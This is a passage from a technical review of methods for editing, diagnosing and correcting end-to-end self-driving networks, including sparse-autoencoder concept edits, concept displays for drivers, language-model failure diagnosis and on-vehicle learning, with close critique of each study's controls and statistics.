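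Nguyen and colleagues also found that the driving score can hide failures on short routes. Their best network's driving score was within 2 points of the rule-based driver's, but its success rate was about 10 points lower. The Shanghai group reported average driving scores and route completion, which don't show how many routes a stitched network passed.

Some newer networks have no obvious point where a new perception module could be joined to the existing planner. *Perception in Plan* (2026) describes a design in which the developing plan guides what the network perceives, so perception and planning happen together. Replacing perception in such a network would also mean changing part of the planner.

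## Experiments that edit concepts inside the network

The stitching experiments match one latent representation to another without anyone needing to know what the numbers in them mean. Other researchers try to interpret a representation by splitting it into features and looking for ones that match something an engineer would recognise, such as a car ahead. They then strengthen or weaken one of these features to see how the planned path changes. If this worked well, a developer could correct a fault by editing one named concept, and an auditor could read the edit directly. Two preprints from 2026 describe attempts at such edits on end-to-end driving networks.

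### From an activation to a named concept

A single number in a layer's output usually responds to several unrelated things, because networks tend to learn more features than a layer has numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network meant to separate these features. Engineers train it on outputs recorded from one layer, leaving the driving network unchanged.

Let x be the layer's output for one scene, a list of numbers called an activation. An encoder E turns x into a list z in which only some entries are above zero, and a matrix D turns z back into an approximation of x:

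z = E(x), x ≈ Dz

Each column of D is a direction in the layer's space, and zᵢ is the strength of direction i in the current scene. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, ‖x − Dz‖². In the TopK version, which both preprints use, the encoder keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero.

Suppose a layer outputs (1.2, 1.7), and the planner brakes at twice the first number minus the second, or 0.7 m/s². The autoencoder represents this output with a single active feature, which has direction (0.6, 0.8) and strength 2, so the reconstruction is (1.2, 1.6). The squared error is about 0.2% of the output's squared length, but using the reconstruction raises the braking to 0.8 m/s². Setting the feature to zero then removes the braking. Inserting the autoencoder therefore increased the braking by 0.1 m/s², and the edit reduced it by 0.8 m/s².

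To name the feature, an engineer collects the recorded scenes in which it is strongest and looks for something they share. If they all show a car ahead, the engineer labels the feature as the "car ahead" concept. This name is a guess, since the scenes may also share a speed or a type of road. To test how the feature affects the plan, the engineer changes zᵢ, multiplies by D, passes the result to the rest of the network and compares the new plan with the old one.

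### Attribution patching and activation patching

Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, used two methods to measure how strongly a feature influences an output. Activation patching is an actual intervention. It replaces the feature's strength zᵢ with its average over the dataset, z̄ᵢ, reruns the later layers and records the change. If f is the output, the influence is

I_act = average of |f(z) − f(z with zᵢ replaced by z̄ᵢ)|

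This takes a separate run for every feature. Attribution patching estimates the change from a derivative:

α = (∂f/∂zᵢ) × (zᵢ − z̄ᵢ)

I_attr = average of |α| × sign of the average α

Attribution patching gets the derivatives for all features from one backward pass, but its estimate of a feature's influence can be badly wrong when the output doesn't change linearly with that feature. Suppose a collision score equals the value of a "car ahead" feature up to 1, then stays at 1. In a scene where the feature is 3 and its average is 0.2, the derivative is zero, so attribution patching gives an influence of zero. Activation patching replaces the 3 with 0.2 and gives an influence of 0.8, because the score falls from 1 to 0.2.

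Motzkus and Bernhard used the quick estimate to choose candidates and then patched them one by one. Patching removes false positives, but it can't recover a feature like the one in this example, which would probably never become a candidate.

### The concepts found in GTRS

The experiments covered two networks, GTRS and iPad, that score candidate paths and choose the best. GTRS is easier to study because it has a separate output, called a head, for each component of the NAVSIM score, such as avoiding collisions or obeying traffic lights, while iPad concentrates on the overall score. Motzkus and Bernhard placed the autoencoder directly before the scoring step, where every candidate path has its own activation. A feature there describes a path in its scene, and an edit can change how GTRS ranks the candidate paths but can't create a new path.

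The researchers named features by looking at the scenes that activated each one most strongly, grouping features that were active together, and tracing features back to regions of the camera image. One group responded to junctions and lane markings, another to following other road users, and another to straight roads. Several features responded to a car ahead but differed in their sensitivity to its distance, type and colour. Feature 162 responded to yellow road markings at left turns. In one scene it was highly active but counted against the chosen path, which went straight. A feature can therefore be highly active without supporting the plan, so an engineer has to measure its activation and its effect on the plan separately.

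The "car ahead" features influenced every scoring head. Their influence on the collision heads grew for paths likely to end in a collision, as an engineer would hope. But feature 58 in this group also influenced the traffic-light score. Motzkus and Bernhard attribute this to a correlation in the data between a car close in front and a nearby junction or red light. A network that relied on this correlation could get the traffic-light score wrong when no car was waiting at the light. The researchers calculated these influences from only the ten scenes that activated each feature most strongly, so the influences may differ in ordinary driving.

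Removing the rear camera from iPad's input left the features unchanged, and Motzkus and Bernhard found no measurable gradient from the network's prediction to that camera. These results don't depend on the names given to the features. An auditor could use a similar test to show that a network has started ignoring a sensor after an update.

### Suppressing three features

Motzkus and Bernhard tried 12 autoencoder settings on GTRS and chose one with 256 features, 64 of them active at a time. It reproduced 99.5% of the variance in the activations. Inserting this autoencoder into GTRS without making any edits lowered the network's score on the extended version of NAVSIM from 0.524 to 0.496, on a scale from 0 to 1.

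They then set features 59, 71 and 177 to zero in every scene. The table compares the result with the unedited autoencoder.

| Measure | Change | Unedited | Three features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended NAVSIM score | +0.0963 | 0.4963 | 0.5926 |
| Original NAVSIM score | +0.0850 | 0.6047 | 0.6897 |
| Staying on the drivable area | +0.1298 | 0.7457 | 0.8754 |
| Driving direction | +0.0702 | 0.8943 | 0.9645 |
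| Time to collision | +0.0663 | 0.9004 | 0.9667 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | +0.0543 | 0.9179 | 0.9722 |
| Traffic lights | +0.0002 | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |
| Progress | −0.1000 | 0.6378 | 0.5378 |

About 0.028 of the 0.096 gain only makes up for the loss from inserting the autoencoder. Compared with the original network, the gain is 0.069. That is still large for an edit without retraining, and it comes from NAVSIM's scoring rather than the edited network's own output scores.

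It is much less clear what the edit did. The three features have no names. Motzkus and Bernhard chose 177 because it had a negative influence on several scoring heads, and the other two because they were correlated with 177 and also influenced several heads. A negative influence can be correct, since a scoring head should give a low score to a path that leaves the road. The sign of the influence is also only an estimate, because the activation-patching formula takes absolute values and the sign comes from attribution patching. The influence was measured by setting a feature to its average, while the edit set it to zero.

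The three features set to zero did not include feature 58, the one with a plausible name and a plausible fault. The traffic-light score could hardly have improved anyway, because it was already 0.9987. The experiment is therefore good evidence that suppressing features can raise the score, but it provides no evidence that correcting a diagnosed concept does. Because all three features were suppressed together, their individual contributions can't be determined from the table.

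The gain may come mostly from more cautious driving. Motzkus and Bernhard describe the edited network as more conservative, and its progress fell by about a sixth. NAVSIM's scoring favors this kind of caution. In the original score, a drop of 0.1 in progress lowers the result by roughly 0.04, while leaving the drivable area makes it zero. A developer might get some of the same gain by capping the speed of the chosen path, which would be much easier to explain.

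Chance may also explain part of the gain. With no features suppressed, changing the autoencoder's size alone changed the extended score substantially. A version with 128 features reproduced 98.1% of the variance and scored 0.418. A version with 1,024 features reproduced 99.2% and scored 0.552, above the original network, so its reconstruction error happened to help. Suppressing three randomly chosen features of similar strength would show how much of the gain was specific to features 59, 71 and 177, but the published comparison doesn't include this control.

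Motzkus and Bernhard also do not say that they chose the features on different drives from the ones in the table. They held out entire driving logs when testing how well features encode the car's speed and route command, so they knew that scenes from the same drive resemble each other. If they did not do the same here, the result may partly reflect choosing features that suited the test scenes. They call the outcome improved closed-loop behaviour, but in NAVSIM the network plans only once per scene.

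### Amplifying features in a single-camera planner

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues at Purdue University built their own network, SMTS, for the experiments in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026). SMTS uses one front camera, four seconds of the car's past motion and a route command (left, right or straight on). It combines these inputs into a single query of 384 numbers, which passes through four blocks of layers. From the final query, the network proposes 50 five-second paths, estimates the displacement error of each and chooses the path with the lowest estimate. Its average error on a Waymo dataset of unusual driving situations was 1.40 m, slightly lower than that of the three networks compared with it.

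They trained a separate autoencoder on the query after each block, each with 384 features, 24 of which are active at a time. The experiments below use the last autoencoder, whose features can influence both the paths that SMTS proposes and the choice between them.

Gagvani and colleagues grouped features that tended to be active in the same scenes and interpreted the four resulting groups as slow straight driving, fast straight driving, slow left turns and slow right turns. The most active group identified the route command in 98.3% of scenes. This result is less impressive than it sounds because the command is one of the network's inputs and goes directly into the query, so the autoencoder mainly had to preserve it.

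In a separate test, Gagvani and colleagues measured how much the features depend on the camera image. They ran 9,000 images through the network, pairing each with the same six combinations of route command and past motion. The image, alone or in combination with the other inputs, accounted for about 33% of the variation in the features, and the command and past motion accounted for the rest. An engineer who names features by looking at camera images could easily give a visual name to a feature that mostly encodes speed.

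To find features that do respond to the scene, they used an image generator to alter one thing in a picture, such as turning a green light red, and kept the other inputs fixed. This produced 615 edited images, including 193 with a light turned red, 145 with an added pedestrian and 46 with an added stop sign. In one example, the red light changed the plan from driving on to a full stop. The generator sometimes made unintended changes. In one case it put a stop sign in an odd place, distorted the scene and deleted parked cars, so a feature's response to such a picture might have little to do with the sign.

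They then amplified one feature at a time:

zᵢ′ = max(0, zᵢ + α sᵢ)

Here sᵢ reflects how much the feature normally varies when it is active, and α rises in steps from 0 to 2. Each feature was tested in the 64 scenes where it was naturally strongest. The best braking feature, number 137, raised braking by 0.715 standard deviations at full strength, and its effect was in the same direction in all 64 scenes. About 72% of its total measured effect was on braking, and the rest was on other outputs, such as curvature or acceleration. The best curvature feature had a consistent effect in only 64% of its scenes.

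Most features were harder to predict. If a feature becomes stronger when a light turns red, amplifying it should make the car brake. For the features that responded most to the stop-inducing edits, the effect on braking was in the predicted direction in 61% of interventions, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation between visual response and braking effect was 0.172, so visual response explains about 3% of the variation in braking effect. Gagvani and colleagues describe the relationship as consistently positive but acknowledge that some visually responsive features don't reliably produce braking.

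For 270 features, Gagvani and colleagues checked whether a feature that is usually strong when the car brakes also causes braking when amplified. The direction matched for 56.7% of them. Larger natural associations tended to go with larger effects, with a correlation of 0.434 for braking and 0.686 for sideways movement. For curvature, however, the correlation was −0.289, and the direction matched only 40.3% of the time. The scenes where a feature is active, which engineers may use to name it, are therefore a poor guide to what an edit will do, especially to steering.

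The effects reported for the strongest features are probably too large. Gagvani and colleagues searched the 340 active features for the largest effects and reported those effects on the same validation scenes. With that many candidates, the largest measured effect is usually partly due to chance. Repeating the measurement for feature 137 on unused drives would take little effort.

### A correction trained on the features

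Gagvani and colleagues also used the features to improve SMTS without changing its weights. They trained an adapter that takes the features, a path and the network's estimate of that path's error, and predicts how far off the estimate is. Adding this prediction to the estimate reduced the displacement error of the chosen path by 3.44%, or roughly 5 cm, and improved the path's average rank from 16.7 to 15.6 out of 50.

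The preprint includes the kind of control that the GTRS experiment lacks. An adapter that used the raw query instead of the sparse features reduced the error by 2.74%, and one with a new encoder trained from scratch reduced it by 2.86%. Most of the gain came from having an adapter, and the sparse features added a little over half a percentage point. The preprint gives no uncertainty intervals for these figures. Early stopping used the validation loss and the final test used the whole validation set, so even this small advantage needs checking on new data.

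The corrected network isn't easy to explain either. Engineers may be able to name the features its adapter receives, but the adapter combines them in a small neural network that nobody has interpreted.

### How the two studies compare

| | Motzkus and Bernhard | Gagvani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network edited | GTRS | SMTS |
| What one activation describes | One candidate path in its scene | The whole scene, before any path exists |
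| Features, and number active at a time | 256, 64 | 384, 24 |
| Edit | Three features set to zero together | One feature increased at a time |
| Scenes tested | NAVSIM evaluation set | The 64 where the feature is strongest |
| Outcome measured | NAVSIM scores | Changes in the planned path |
| Separate data for choosing features | None stated | No |

The studies complement each other, but together they don't test a full update. Motzkus and Bernhard measured whether an edit improved the score across the test set, without knowing what the features meant. Gagvani and colleagues knew much more about what individual features do, but they measured each one where it was already strong and didn't test whether the resulting plan was better. Their sweep only increased features, so it doesn't show what suppressing one would do. Neither study reports which scenes went from pass to fail or tests an edited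 network in closed loop.

### Concept displays for drivers

A different design builds named concepts into the network from the start. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) tested this design in a real car with Motional, a robotaxi developer. The planner reads a list of detected objects, so it isn't an end-to-end driving network. It proposes several paths and gives each a reward for resembling human driving.

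Kenny and colleagues' method, CW-Net, replaces the last layer of this planner with two new ones. The first estimates the probability of labelled situations such as "close to cyclist", and the second calculates the reward from those estimates alone. They froze the rest of the planner and trained the new layers to recognise the situations and to choose the same paths as before. In closed-loop simulation, driving scores changed by less than 1%.

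They call the explanations causally faithful because the chosen path depends only on the concept values. This is true of the values, but it doesn't make their labels correct. On held-out data, only 23% of the concept detections were correct, yet the planner drove almost exactly as before. The concept values must have carried most of the information it needed to choose a path, probably including information unrelated to their labels.

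Even so, the display helped a safety driver on a closed course. The car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The display showed a high probability for "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place with a similar pattern of probabilities, which ruled out the cone as the cause. To confirm that the concept caused the stop, the team would have had to change the concept's value and see whether the car drove on.

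In another test, the car always stopped for a cyclist, but the probability of "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed this and began approaching more slowly. Later analysis showed that the planner had no suitable input for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist. A separate rule-based system had stopped the car each time, so an auditor who checked only whether the car stopped would have missed the planner's failure.

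Kenny and colleagues then showed these situations to 120 people online. The control half of the design used a generic explanation, and the other half used CW-Net's. Participants rated how far they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief. Average agreement was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanation and 5.46 with the generic one, a large difference (p < 0.001). This shows that people change their minds when a display points to another cause. In all three situations the display pointed away from a mistaken belief, so the study can't show whether people would also follow a misleading display. With a precision of 23%, the display would often be misleading, and people would need to notice when it was.

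The work appeared in Nature on 2 September 2026, along with further studies. According to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, one study involved nine Motional experts and 30 other people. Another analysed 99 people and compared the concept display with information about speed and steering. Participants with the concept display predicted the car's behaviour better, including in surprising events. However, a human was driving in the public-road recordings used for the 99-person study, so the planner's concepts presumably didn't cause the movements participants were predicting. According to The Rundown, the researchers also cautioned that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities, and that they had tested one type of planner in a limited set of situations.

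MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* says the published version gives accurate explanations and was trained on 130 million examples. This may be an improvement on the 2024 figures, but The Rundown notes that the supplementary results still contain classification errors. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, adds that the planner was an earlier experimental version with known gaps. A planner with fewer gaps would give a driver fewer chances to learn from the display.

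Each of these studies used only one version of a planner, and none tested whether concepts help people understand how an updated car differs from the one they were used to.

### Whether a concept edit is a transparent update

A concept edit is easy to record. Setting a feature to zero has the same effect as erasing one column of D, so the release record needs only the checkpoint, the autoencoder and the feature's number. The developer can reverse the edit by removing the autoencoder.

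It could also have a more predictable reach than an ordinary adapter. Suppressing feature i removes zᵢdᵢ from the reconstruction, where dᵢ is column i of D. If the feature is inactive, there is nothing to remove. Reconstruction error spoils this, because inserting the autoencoder changes the activation in every scene. But the developer could keep the original activation and subtract only the feature's contribution:

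x_new = x − zᵢdᵢ

The network would then produce exactly the old plan in any scene where the feature is never active. Before making the edit, the developer could run the encoder on stored recordings and list the scenes where the plan might change. This would help an auditor, but neither preprint tested it.

The list would be short only if features were rarely active. In SMTS, each scene has one activation and at most 24 of 384 features are active, so the average feature is active in at most about 6% of scenes. GTRS scores many candidate paths per scene, and a quarter of the features are active for each one. A typical feature is therefore probably active for at least one candidate in most scenes, so the list would rule out very little.

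The edit's name can be misleading even in the scenes the edit does reach. Feature 137, the strongest braking feature in SMTS, belongs to the group labelled as fast straight driving. An engineer who suppressed it to stop the car from speeding might weaken the car's braking. The name might still be reasonable, since cars brake hardest from high speed, but it doesn't indicate this effect.

Features with several roles are harder to edit. Suppressing feature 58 in GTRS might remove its false link to traffic lights, but the feature also influences the collision heads. A developer would want to cut only the false link. Motzkus and Bernhard point out that GTRS's separate heads make such an edit possible, but the edit they tested removed three features from all the heads at once. They also found several partly redundant "car ahead" features, so if one is suppressed, the others may preserve the fault.

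Concept edits are also short-lived. The autoencoder's features are specific to the checkpoint it was trained on. After the next update, the same column of D may no longer represent a meaningful concept, and the developer would have to train a new autoencoder or recheck the old names. If a fleet received a concept edit in one release and ordinary fine-tuning in the next, the fine-tuning could unintentionally undo the correction.

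To claim that a concept edit is transparent, a developer would have to name the feature and write down the expected change before testing. The test would use new drives and compare the edited network with the deployed checkpoint, an unedited autoencoder, and versions with random features of similar strength suppressed. It would count regressions scene by scene. It would also need to run in closed loop, because a car that makes a sixth less progress may score well in a four-second test but then fail to clear a junction before the lights change.

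## Experiments that diagnose a failure before retraining

Besides editing a concept in the network directly, a developer can use a diagnosis to decide what the network should learn next. A car that brakes late because it failed to detect a pedestrian needs different training data from one that detected her but predicted that she would wait. Several recent systems automate this choice, using the stated cause of a failure to select the training data, the loss, or the part of the system to change.

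Their developers all report better driving after retraining. It is less clear how much the diagnosis contributed, because extra training on difficult scenes could help even if the diagnosis were wrong.

### A language model that requests training scenes

At many car companies, a product manager studies a failure and asks a data team to collect similar scenes. *CorrectAD* (Ma, Zhou et al., 2025) automates this routine. It counts a planned path as a failure if the path comes too close to a vehicle, pedestrian or barrier in the recording. An agent built on GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images, then receives the camera views overlaid with the planner's detections, predictions and path. The agent classifies the cause as foreground, background or weather, describes it in detail, and writes a data request, such as "dimly lit scenarios with blurry or unclear road markings".

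The agent then finds training scenes that fit the request and passes their descriptions and layouts to a video generator, which produces matching camera footage. Ma and colleagues fine-tune the planner on the old and new data together and repeat the cycle, three times in the main experiment. They do not mention freezing any weights. Because the layouts come from existing scenes, the new footage probably adds more variety in appearance than in how people and vehicles move.

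The table shows open-loop results for UniAD on nuScenes.

| Extra training data | Average path error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (original UniAD) | 1.03 m | 0.31% |
| Random duplicates of training scenes | 1.09 m | 0.35% |
| Generated footage, no diagnosis | 1.06 m | 0.31% |
| Diagnosis, no generated footage | 1.03 m | 0.29% |
| Diagnosis and generated footage | 0.98 m | 0.19% |

Generated footage helped only when the agent chose what to generate. This is good evidence that targeting matters, but weaker evidence that the diagnoses were right. Ma and colleagues attribute the gain to similarity between the generated scenes and the validation failures. They compared keywords describing each, and the two distributions moved closer with every cycle. An agent that requested scenes resembling the failures, without naming a cause, might have done as well, but they did not test one.

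The abstract also overstates the result. It reports that the system corrected 62.5% of UniAD's failures, but the detailed counts show a fall from 22 to 14. The 62.5% matches the share of failures that the last cycle left unresolved, 10 of 16. The abstract reports a 27% fall in collisions on a private dataset, but the paper gives no collision rate for that dataset. The path error on it did fall by 27%, from 0.85 to 0.62 m.

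Those counts are still useful because few papers in this area report individual regressions. The three cycles repaired 4, 6 and 6 scenarios and caused 1, 3 and 4 regressions. McNemar's test on the last cycle's six repairs and four regressions gives a p-value of about 0.75, so the last cycle alone is no evidence of improvement.

### Diagnoses from simulator records

A diagnosis is easier to check if it comes from the simulator, because anyone with the simulator can reproduce it. In *RefineDrive*, Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran a vision-language-action model with 4 billion weights on NAVSIM's training scenes and collected the paths that hit something or left the road. For a collision, the diagnosis gives the time, the type of object, its position relative to the car and its location in the front camera image. For a road departure, it gives the time and the side.

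Each diagnosis comes with a corrected path. To find it, Sun and colleagues search a bank of human paths from other scenes, starting with those most similar to the failed path, and take the first one that is safe in the current scene. They don't use the human driver's path from the current scene because it may differ from the failed path in ways unrelated to the fault. For example, if the model turned left slightly too wide, the correction is likely to be a tighter left turn, even if the human driver waited instead of turning.

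The model first trains on 32,650 of these records. It receives the scene and the failed path, and learns to produce the diagnosis followed by the corrected path. Reinforcement learning comes next, with the reward

R = 2F + (1 − 0.5F)·S + 0.25·F·P

F is 1 if the path avoids collisions, stays on the road and keeps a safe time to collision, and 0 otherwise. S scores safety margins from 0 to 1, and P scores progress. An unsafe path scores at most 1 and a safe one at least 2, so the model can't make up for a collision by driving further. While driving, the model plans directly from the scene without writing a diagnosis. Sun and colleagues don't say whether any weights stay frozen during training.

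The next table shows scores on the original NAVSIM test.

| Correction training | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7 | 91.2 |
| Human path, with diagnosis | 88.2 | 91.6 |
| Nearby safe path, no diagnosis | 88.3 | 91.3 |
| Nearby safe path, with diagnosis | 88.6 | 91.7 |

The last two rows come closer than anything else in these papers to isolating the effect of a diagnosis, because both use the same corrected paths. The diagnosis added 0.3 points before reinforcement learning and 0.4 after it, about a tenth of the total gain. Reinforcement learning without any correction training added 3.5 points.

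Sun and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so it is unclear whether the 0.3-point difference is more than chance. Results in *CLOVER* varied very little between seeds, which is mildly reassuring, but they came from a different planner. The diagnosis also trains the model to locate objects in the image, which might improve its driving even if it learned nothing about why its paths fail.

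These diagnoses are reliable partly because they describe a failure without explaining its cause. For example, a record that the car hit a cyclist on its left after 2.5 seconds does not show whether the network missed the cyclist or misjudged the gap. *Unleashing VLA Potentials in Autonomous Driving via Explicit Learning from Failures* (2026) goes further, using a teacher model to look for the mistake in the driving model's reasoning. In one example, the driving model placed an obstacle 15.57 m ahead, while the teacher placed it at 11.43 m. An engineer could check the distance against the recording, but would still have to show that correcting the driving model's estimate changes the path.

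The diagnoses also cover only collisions and road departures. On NAVSIM's extended measures, RefineDrive scored 98.1 for driving direction, compared with 99.5 for DriveFine, a similar model. Sun and colleagues don't report their model's score before the update, so it's unclear whether the training caused the difference.

### Failures assigned to decisions or skills

In a system with several parts, a diagnosis can determine which one to change. *AgentMoT* (Huang, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with three ways to plan a path, which differ in how much reasoning and prediction they use. A small network called the Router picks one. A language-model agent can also hand control to a skill, a separate tool for a task such as passing an obstruction or yielding to an ambulance.

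After a failed drive on a training route, GPT-6 reviews the paths, decisions and recorded violations. It attributes the failure to the planned path, the choice of planning method, the agent's decision or the execution of a skill, and separates out events that the scenario caused. If a skill was at fault, a coding agent changes the skill or the software that runs it, and the researchers review the change before new drives begin. An auditor can read a code change much more easily than a change to millions of weights.

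Huang and colleagues also use the records from these drives to train the Router, an adapter on the agent, and a small classifier that decides when to consult the agent. To train the Router, they score the plans from all three methods in the same recorded scene, and they use written rules to label the agent's decisions. None of the labels come from GPT-6's attributions, so the attributions direct the code changes but have little direct influence on the weights. The cycle doesn't retrain the planning methods, so if all three plan badly in some situation, it can only work around the fault with a skill.

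AgentMoT achieved a driving score of 94.48 and a success rate of 85.45% on Bench2Drive's 220 routes. With skills disabled, the figures were 89.70 and 73.64%. The skills and the agent were useful, but this comparison doesn't show whether GPT-6's attributions improved them. To find out, Huang and colleagues would have had to compare the skills before and after the code changes.

The ablation tests removed components one at a time on a selection of 60 routes. Undoing the agent's closed-loop training lowered the success rate from 90% to 85%, a difference of three routes. None of the tests removed the failure attribution or replaced it with a random one.

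### Learning on the vehicle

The method in Jin, Qian and colleagues (2025), *EvoPSF*, which a later version calls OEL-AD, updates the weights during driving. It needs a planner that gives several candidate paths with probabilities pₘ. When the probabilities are spread out, their entropy is high:

H = −Σ pₘ log pₘ

If H reaches a threshold, the method starts an update. It selects the 35 road users that receive the most attention from the planner, meaning those whose features get the largest weights when the planner combines information about the scene. It then compares where the network expected each one to be in the next frame with where the network's own detector finds them:

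L = Σ (|x_predicted − x_detected| + |y_predicted − y_detected|)

The sum includes only detections above a confidence threshold. If the network predicted a pedestrian at (10.0, 2.0) and then detects her at (9.6, 1.5), the difference adds 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 m to the loss. One step of gradient descent then changes the network's weights.

High entropy is a rough sign of trouble. If a planner gives 50% each to two equally safe ways around a parked van, the entropy is 0.69. If it gives 99% to a path that hits a pedestrian and 1% to one that doesn't, the entropy is only 0.06. With a threshold of 0.5, the method would update the planner in the van case but not in the pedestrian case. The update also comes too late to change the plan that triggered it, because computing the loss requires the next frame.

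The method treats the detector's output as correct, so it can't fix the network's errors on pedestrians the detector misses, and it can train the network to repeat the detector's mistakes. The collision rate was 0.548% when Jin and colleagues removed the confidence filter, and 0.177% when they kept the filter but used all road users instead of the selected ones. They report that the full method worked better than either version, but the quality of the detections evidently mattered more than the selection.

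Jin and colleagues tested the method on nuScenes recordings, including a split in which the network trained in Singapore and then adapted in Boston. They report better planning in Boston and in simulated bad weather. All of these tests were open-loop. In the later version, they acknowledge that the method does nothing specific to prevent catastrophic forgetting.

### Version records and rollback on a learning car

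If each car updates its own weights, a fleet of 10,000 cars could soon contain 10,000 different networks, and the hash in the release record would match none of them.

To investigate a crash, an engineer needs the weights the network was using at the time. The car could save them after every update, but a network with 100 million four-byte weights fills 400 megabytes, so 700 updates in an hour would produce 280 gigabytes. The car could instead log the camera frames and settings used for each update, and the engineer could repeat the updates from the original checkpoint. But small rounding differences between computers might produce slightly different weights, and these differences could grow over hundreds of updates.

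Rolling a car back to its factory checkpoint is simple, but the car loses everything useful it has learned since. Rolling back to an intermediate version requires a saved copy and some idea of which update caused the problem. If a car starts braking late after 500 updates, many small changes may have combined to cause it, and removing the last one may not help.

A developer could keep the diagnosis but remove learning on the vehicle. The car would record when the planner was uncertain, which road users it selected and how far off the predictions were, then send this data to the data centre. The fleet would adapt more slowly, but every car would run a tested version.

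### Plausible sentences and high attention

*CorrectAD* gives an example of a convincing explanation that was wrong. In a rainy scene, the planned path came too close to an object in a recording. The agent blamed a slippery road and poor visibility, and both a simpler version of the agent and the human experts also mentioned the slippery road. But no car drove the planned path, so the road's grip could not have caused the failure. Rain might have blurred the camera image.

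Ma and colleagues measured the agent's accuracy by how closely its explanations matched the experts', so this shared mistake would have raised its score. The agent was also likely to guess, because it was told that the planner had failed and instructed to imagine the planner's reasoning without access to its internal calculations. A language model can nearly always find something in a picture that might explain a collision.

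Attention weights are measured inside the network, but they can also mislead, because the planner multiplies each road user's weight by values computed from that road user's features. Suppose a van has a weight of 0.8 and a value that adds 0.1 m/s² of braking, while a pedestrian has a weight of 0.2 and a value that adds 2 m/s². The van contributes 0.08 m/s² of braking and the pedestrian contributes 0.4 m/s², five times as much.

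A road user may strongly affect the plan without contributing to the failure. For example, a good planner should pay close attention to the car in front. Jin and colleagues state that the road users the planner attends to most are primarily responsible for planning failures, and point out that poor predictions and poor plans occur together in their results. But heavy rain could make both worse without either causing the other. To test the claim, they could correct the prediction for one road user and check whether the plan improves.

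### Which comparisons the papers made

| Method | Random or untargeted data | Same training without the diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis | Equal amount of ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorrectAD | Yes | Partly | No | Not stated |
| RefineDrive | No | Yes | No | No |
| AgentMoT | No | No | No | No |
| EvoPSF | No | Partly | No | No |

The "partly" for CorrectAD refers to the version that generated footage without the agent, which removed both the diagnosis and the search for similar scenes. For EvoPSF, it refers to the versions that updated on every frame or used every road user. Those versions also changed the amount of training data, so they don't show whether EvoPSF chose the right frames or road users.

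*FIRE-VLA* (Dou, 2026) makes a more careful comparison with ordinary training, but its method diagnoses very little. The method finds scenes where a model's four sampled paths are all poor and score about the same, so ordinary reinforcement learning gets little training signal from them. A frozen copy of the model is then given the path the human took and acts as a teacher.

Both methods started from the same checkpoint and used the same 1,200 scenes, 4,800 sampled paths and 150 updates. On 6,019 nuScenes samples, the share of persistent failures was 13.03% with ordinary reinforcement learning and 11.20% with Dou's method. The 95% interval for the difference, 1.11 to 2.55 percentage points, accounts for samples coming from the same scene. But of the 484 samples on which the starting checkpoint failed persistently, ordinary training repaired 113 and Dou's method repaired 122, a difference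 that could easily be chance.

The teacher also needed extra computation, so the two methods did not use equal amounts. The main comparison has no version that teaches on randomly chosen scenes, so the gain may come from showing the teacher the human's path, regardless of which scenes the method selects.

### An experiment that would be sufficient

A developer has to show that the stated cause produced the failure and that targeting this cause in training works better than targeting something else.

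A developer can test a diagnosis by rerunning the failure and changing one thing at a time. *CARE* (2026), which concerns customer-service agents, describes replays that vary the model, its instructions and its tools separately, and keeps the label "unknown" when the replays can't isolate a cause. Suppose the diagnosis for a late stop is that the network predicted a pedestrian would wait. An engineer replaces only the pedestrian's predicted path with the path the pedestrian took. The diagnosis has good support if the car now brakes in time, but still brakes late when the engineer corrects only the pedestrian's detected position. In a network like UniAD, the planner also uses grid features, so the engineer may have to change those by activation patching.

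For the second, the developer trains several versions from the deployed checkpoint, using the same amount of data and computation for each and repeating each with several seeds. One version gets training based on the diagnosis. Each of the others gets ordinary driving, randomly chosen failures, scenes that merely look like the failure, or training based on a wrong diagnosis. The wrong diagnosis should come from another failure, so that it is equally detailed and plausible. With only three broad categories, as in CorrectAD, many diagnoses taken from other failures would be right by accident, so the developer would have to check for this.

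Each of the four methods would need little redesign to include such a control. Ma and colleagues could swap the data requests between failures. Sun and colleagues could swap the diagnoses and keep the corrected paths. Huang and colleagues could have the coding agent work on a randomly chosen skill, and Jin and colleagues could select 35 road users at random.

At 381 points in their training drives, Huang and colleagues chose at random whether to let the agent decide, force it to request a skill or prevent it from using one. They did this to collect more varied training data, but comparing the outcomes could also show whether the skill itself prevented failures.

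The final test should run in closed loop on new scenes, some with the same cause of failure and some that only look similar, and count repairs and regressions in each group. If the diagnosis is correct, the update should help most in the scenes with the same cause. If the version based on the wrong diagnosis does just as well, the developer may still want to release the update, but shouldn't cite the diagnosis in the release record as the reason it works.

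## Experiments that confine a correction to unsafe cases

Choosing the right training data doesn't control where the effects of training appear, as the collapse of the adapters in ContinualDrive showed. Some recent methods therefore freeze the deployed network and add a rule that applies the correction only where the network seems likely to fail. In simplified form, the car follows

new path = old path + g × correction

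where g is 1 when the rule applies the correction and 0 otherwise. While g is 0, the car plans exactly as it did before the update, which an adapter that is always active can't promise. However, the rule can be wrong. If g is 0 when a pedestrian steps out, the fault remains. If g is 1 when she is only waiting at the kerb, the correction may cause a new fault.

### R2SE and its specialist

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, call the original network a generalist and add a specialist for the scenes it handles worst. Their method, R2SE, first runs the generalist on its own training scenes and gives each one a difficulty score:

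difficulty = (1 − S) + 0.1·P + 0.01·H

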